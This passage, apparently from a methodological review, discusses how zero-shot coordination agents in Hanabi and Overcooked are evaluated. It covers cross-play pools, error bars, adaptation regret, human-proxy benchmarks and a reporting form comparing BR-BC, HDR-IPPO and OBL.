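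In the cat-and-dog game, this produced fully compatible agents when there were four numbers. Alice has exactly four actions, so she uses all of them to reveal the number, and Bob learns to guess only when he has seen the animal. With two, three, five or six numbers, agents from some pairs of runs were still incompatible.

For Hanabi, Lucas and Allen added the AP method to SAD and paired 128 agents from nine methods, with 2,500 games per pairing. The table omits the three methods in $\mathcal{B}$.

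| Method | Self-play | Within-method | Between-method | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD + AUX | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD + OP | 23.9 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| SAD + AUX + OP | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-belief learning (OBL), level 5 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD + AP | 21.6 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
| SAD + AUX + AP | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

OBL has the highest within-method score and the lowest between-method score of all nine methods, and it scores almost nothing with self-play agents. Hui and colleagues found the same pattern with 40 self-play partners, where OBL's score fell from 23.80 to 3.80. Across the nine methods, the correlation between within-method and between-method scores is only 0.24, but without OBL, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.95.

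The between-method formula may also put OBL at a disadvantage because it excludes partners trained with the agent's own method. This leaves OBL agents with no partners from related methods, while SAD + AUX agents still play with SAD + AUX + OP and SAD + AUX + AP agents. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen took from earlier work, 92 build on VDN and 74 use SAD. They warn that a pool can favour one family of methods and that scores from different pools are not comparable. Even one-sided tests can differ in their partners, since Hui and colleagues count SAD + AUX among the self-play partners and Lucas and Allen don't.

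In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) found a good predictor of how well two agents play together. They pair an agent with a test partner and measure the share of the partner's turns on which it makes the same move as the agent's training partner would have. This share correlates with the cross-play score at 0.87 for IQL agents and 0.91 for SAD agents. A between-method score therefore depends heavily on whether the pool contains partners like the ones the agent trained with.

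### Whether the demand is fair

Bard and colleagues wanted Hanabi agents to recognise their partners' intentions and adapt to many possible strategies. Hui and colleagues take the score of 3.80 as a sign that OBL lacks a genuine ability to coordinate with strangers. Nekoei and colleagues (2023) doubt that it is reasonable to demand such broad adaptability. Citing Cui and colleagues' work on k-level reasoning, they argue that good self-play policies in Hanabi may overlap little with policies suited to coordination, so no single algorithm can be expected to play well with every expert.

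The cat-and-dog game illustrates their point. Suppose half of the Alices in a pool use "light on" for a cat and the other half use it for a dog. In Lucas and Allen's version, Bob gains 10 for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one and can leave for 0.5. If he meets each Alice only once, guessing earns 0 on average, so his best choice is to leave. Every Alice is an expert who scores 10 with her own partner, so a table that lists Bob's 0.5 beside their 10 makes him look incompetent even though he played optimally.

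Nobody knows the corresponding ceiling for a pool of Hanabi agents, but a developer can estimate it by training an agent with that pool. In Lifelong Hanabi, the learner that practised with five incompatible partners at once reached 0.70 of the maximum, or 17.5 points. That learner had access to the partners (code UP), so its score is a reference for the other scores and shouldn't be ranked with them.

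A low score with self-play agents is also weak evidence about other partners. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) paired several methods with programs that imitate human players, and OBL had the best two-player score, 21.04. Those OBL agents were level 4 and Lucas and Allen tested level 5, but one level hardly explains a difference of 20 points. Requiring agents to score well with self-play bots seems fair when they will meet such bots in use, for example on a site where anyone can upload one. Otherwise, the requirement mostly rewards agents for coping with habits that exist in a single training run.

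### When two teams implement the same method

Even for the same method, results vary between research groups. Plain SAD averaged 2.52 with partners from other runs in the 2020 study, 4.38 in the 2021 study and 14.12 in the experiments of Yu and colleagues. Adding Other-Play raised SAD's average by 12.80 points in the 2020 study but lowered it by 2.77 in Yu and colleagues' experiments. Muglich and colleagues report that the batch size, the number of graphics processors used for simulation, the network and the seeds can all shift a group's average.

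This is awkward for within-method tests, which almost always use one team's code with different seeds. Two firms that agree on Other-Play would each write their own. Wolski and colleagues tested in August 2026 whether that matters. They wrote several implementations of Other-Play, trained several seeds of each, and compared two averages. Let $X_{km}$ be the average cross-play score of a policy from implementation $k$ with a policy from implementation $m$, where $X_{kk}$ leaves out pairings of a policy with itself. For $K$ implementations, the two averages are

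$$\text{WIXP} = \frac{X_{11} + X_{22} + \dots + X_{KK}}{K}, \qquad \text{XIXP} = \frac{\sum_{k \neq m} X_{km}}{K(K-1)}$$

WIXP is cross-play within implementations and XIXP is cross-play across them. If details of the code create their own conventions, XIXP will be lower than WIXP.

The team started from independent PPO with three kinds of network and two entropy coefficients. They then varied details that a paper may leave open, such as the learning-rate schedule, the initial weights, the number of layers, the clipping rules and the discount factor. They trained each of the 22 implementations with eight seeds, which produced 176 policies. The team discarded the eleven implementations that averaged less than 5 points in self-play. The other eleven scored 4.89 within implementations and 4.85 across them.

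The gap of 0.04 is well inside the margin of error. The 95 per cent interval for the within-implementation average runs from 4.61 to 5.17, so a true loss of around 0.3 points, or 7 per cent, would still fit the data. For Other-Play in this game, the easier test with different seeds looks like a decent substitute for the more laborious one.

It is unclear how far this result generalizes, because the experiment covers only one game (Yokai), one method and one underlying algorithm. A single team also wrote all 22 versions, so the versions presumably share one reading of the method and one list of symmetries, and two firms might well differ on both. Plain independent PPO could easily fail the same test in Hanabi, because its agents are compatible only if both developers choose high and similar entropy coefficients.

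Discarding half of the implementations is defensible, because a real developer can also check an agent's self-play before pairing it with other partners. But the result then applies only to teams whose first attempt works or who notice that it doesn't. The discarded half included all the feed-forward networks, which have no memory, so if a specification didn't mention memory, some teams would end up with nothing usable.

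### Why pairing every seed with every other misleads

The usual standard errors count pairings that share an agent as independent, and a simple model shows how much that matters. With $m$ agents, suppose the score of agents $i$ and $j$ is $\mu + a_i + a_j$, where $a_i$ is the amount by which agent $i$ raises or lowers the score of any team it joins. The average over all pairings is then

$$\mu + \frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i$$

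The average depends on only $m$ independent quantities, however many pairings there are. If $a_i$ has a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the average is $2/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.58 points with 12 agents. The usual formula treats the 132 ordered pairings as independent and gives about 0.11, a fifth of the correct value.

With each agent in only one pairing, as Forkel and colleagues propose, $2m$ agents give $m$ independent results in a two-player game. If $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are the pairs' scores and $\hat{\mu}$ is their average, the standard error is

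$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(x_j - \hat{\mu})^2}$$

In the example, six separate pairs give an expected error of about 0.58, as they should. The average over all pairings is still at least as precise as the average over separate pairs, so a developer can report the average over all pairings and use the separate pairs to calculate a cautious error bar.

Valid error bars take a lot of computing in larger games. Five-player Hanabi needs five agents per independent result, and each agent takes more than 100 hours on a graphics processor, so ten results would take over 5,000 hours. This is partly why Forkel and colleagues themselves used the usual formula for their main Hanabi scores.

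Playing more games gives a more precise score for a given set of agents, but it doesn't show how much the score would vary with a different set. Lucas and Allen report standard errors of 0.02 or less because their agents played almost 41 million games. They had only five OBL agents, though, and another five might score differently by far more than 0.02.

### Contact before the score counts

A developer may let an agent practise with a new partner before the games that count. Nekoei and colleagues proposed in 2023 to score the whole practice period. For learner $i$ and partner $j$, the adaptation regret after $T$ games is

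$$R_T(i,j) = T\,C_j^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{ij}^t\right]$$

where $C_{ij}^t$ is the score in game $t$ and $C_j^*$ is an upper limit on what anyone could score with that partner. They set the limit to 25 for every partner. They also consider the partner's self-play score, or the score of an agent trained specially for that partner, which would stop one difficult partner from dominating the total.

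Suppose learner A scores 12, 13, 14 and 15 in its first four games with a partner, and learner B scores 4, 12, 18 and 22. With a limit of 25, their regrets (the total points by which they fall short of the limit) are 46 and 44. These are almost equal, although A is the better choice for a single game and B for a long collaboration. Nekoei and colleagues therefore also report scores at fixed points during practice.

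They ask for partners that are strong and different from each other, and measure both for a set of $n$ partners:

$$\text{Strength} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \frac{C_j^*}{25}, \qquad \text{Diversity} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i \neq j}\frac{C_{ij}}{25}$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the cross-play score of partners $i$ and $j$. Five partners that can each reach 24 points but average 5 points when paired with one another have a strength of 0.96 and a diversity of 0.8.

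The learners needed millions of games to adapt to partners from other methods. Even with careful tuning, none adapted well in fewer than thousands of games. Two-player games between people last about 65 moves in the recordings that Dizdarević and colleagues released. At ten seconds a move, playing a million such games nonstop would take one person more than 20 years.

Plain IQL often adapted as quickly as OBL. With the most varied set of partners, the two started with about the same score, IQL was ahead after 20,000 steps of practice, and OBL was ahead after 200,000. With the other two sets, OBL started much lower and was still behind at 20,000. IQL and VDN also adapted better than their Other-Play versions, so training that helps an agent in its first meeting with a partner doesn't necessarily help it learn from later ones.

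Each method supplied one randomly chosen agent, and during practice every learner used the IQL update, regardless of which method had trained it before. The study therefore compares the methods only as starting points for IQL. Some of the slowness in adaptation came from settings chosen for self-play, where games are plentiful. Running fewer games in parallel, keeping a smaller replay buffer and raising the learning rate all sped up adaptation, up to a point.

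Newer work tries to avoid long practice. In a February 2026 paper by Ni and colleagues, agents watch how the partner behaves and then pick a specialist prepared in advance. Dizdarević and colleagues replace the practice games with recordings, giving developers 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games between people. They call this offline, one-sided adaptation, since the test partners' networks stay fixed and only the developer's agent can adjust.

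So far, the recordings have not made up for a weaker method. An agent that only imitates the recorded two-player games scores 2.12 with the test partners. BR-BC, which trains an agent as the best response to such an imitator, scores 19.41, still below the 21.04 of OBL, which uses no recordings. BR-BC does better with more data. It scores 22.59 when the imitator has learned from the full collection of about 100,000 two-player games, and with three players the larger collection raises its score from 11.89 to 18.80.

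### People and programs that imitate them

Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat, which is why Dizdarević and colleagues built stand-ins, or human proxies. They first trained networks to predict the moves in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. Pure imitators play badly once a game leaves familiar territory, and the two-player ones lost all their lives in 11 to 18 per cent of games with their own copies. The team therefore trained them further in self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the imitator $\pi_{BC}$:

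$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPPO}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{BC}(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid h)\right)$$

The finished two-player proxies lose all their lives in at most 0.1 per cent of such games. They predict 63 per cent of human moves in games outside their training data, a few percentage points less than the imitators.

To test with the proxies, a team registers its experiment in advance and receives a key for one run of 1,000 games on the organisers' server. The result goes on a public leaderboard. The team never gets a copy of the proxies, so it can't train against them or try ten versions and report only the best. The leaderboard lists medians as well as means. With two players, Other-Play has a mean of 13.91 and a median of 19, so many of its games go well and many end in zero.

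An optional second test measures how well agents predict human moves, which is a different skill from playing well. The pure imitator has the lowest prediction loss of the tested methods but also the lowest score in play. BR-BC has the second-highest score in play and one of the highest prediction losses.

Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the proxies in games with people, which is the main gap. They also provide only two proxies for each team size, and all of them learned from one community, whose members follow a published collection of conventions. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, point out that games from such a community show taught play rather than typical human play. The released recordings are also selected by score, so a developer who learns from them sees very little of how human teams fail. No two-player game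 in them scores below 13, and the average is above 23, compared with 18.52 in a broader sample from the same site.

Fukushima and Puphal also offer a way to find the cause of a low score. For each card played, they calculate how likely the play was to fail given only the hints and the visible cards, then compare this with how often such plays failed. In the broader sample, people's plays failed 26 percentage points less often than predicted, compared with 22 for level-5 OBL agents. Most of the remaining difference between people and OBL comes from hints that point to a card other than the one they touch. People use these in a few per cent of their plays, and no level of OBL has learned to use them properly. An agent could lose points with human proxies for this reason, and the average score alone wouldn't show why.

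Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, used both proxies and people. Their method penalises practice partners for going near certain states, so that the partners find detours and the learner meets a wider range of behaviour. They tested it in the Overcooked kitchens in several steps:

1. Train ten seeds per method and measure self-play and within-method cross-play.
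2. Pair the agents with partners from the other methods.
3. Pair them with proxies trained on human games.
4. Let 40 people play 60-second games with agents from five seeds per method, without telling them which method they are playing with, and vary the order of the methods so that practice favours none of them.
5. Count collisions per delivered dish and ask the players to rate how smoothly the team worked.

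Their method scored highest in all five kitchens, whether the partners were proxies or people. Running both tests provides a check on the proxies, and in this case the results agreed on the best method. Using several seeds is also a clear improvement on the earlier Other-Play test, which used one bot to represent each method.

However, the methods did not have equal resources. Most, including the new one, trained for 30 million steps, but one baseline trained for 100 million and another for 3 billion. These differences favour the baselines, if anything. On the other hand, Kang and colleagues tuned their own method for each environment and ran the baselines from their official implementations.

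Tests with other bots are a poor substitute for either kind of human test. Lucas and Allen left open whether between-method scores predict which teammates people prefer, and the ratings in the 241-person study suggest that the scores don't.

### A reporting form, filled in

A short form can show when a method used each resource and whether the methods it is compared with had it too, which a list of codes can't. The example below covers BR-BC in the two-player human-proxy test, beside two methods from the same leaderboard. HDR-IPPO applies the method used to create the human proxies to the small set of recordings.

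| | BR-BC | HDR-IPPO | OBL, level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available in training | A simulator | A simulator | A simulator that can replace hidden cards, and true hands for the belief model |
| Available for preparing partners | 1,858 recorded games, used to build an imitated partner | The same games, used to build a starting policy | No recordings |
| Link to the test partners | Recordings from the same community | The same | None |
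| Choice of agent | Best of three seeds by prediction loss | The same | Released agent |
| Network | No memory | Memory | Memory |
| Available at test | 1,000 games, no further training | The same | The same |
| Mean and median score | 19.41 and 20 | 12.76 and 15 | 21.04 and 22 |
| Tested with people | No | No | Not in this comparison |

HDR-IPPO is the baseline that had the same recordings as BR-BC, so the recordings can't explain BR-BC's 6.65-point lead over it. The difference in networks might explain some of the lead, although BR-BC's network was the one without memory.

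Estimating how much the recordings help requires a different baseline. Independent PPO without recordings, also on a network without memory, scored 10.16. By that comparison, the recordings and the imitated partner together add about nine points, but the baseline had only one seed, and anyone filling in the form would have to note that.

OBL and BR-BC each had something the other lacked, so OBL is not a baseline for BR-BC in this sense. A developer who has recordings but can't replace hidden cards in the simulator should choose BR-BC despite its lower score. A developer with neither recordings nor that ability would want another column in the table, for independent PPO with the high entropy coefficient that Forkel and colleagues used. If PPO scored near 21 with the same proxies, neither the recordings nor the belief model would be worth the effort in that setting.
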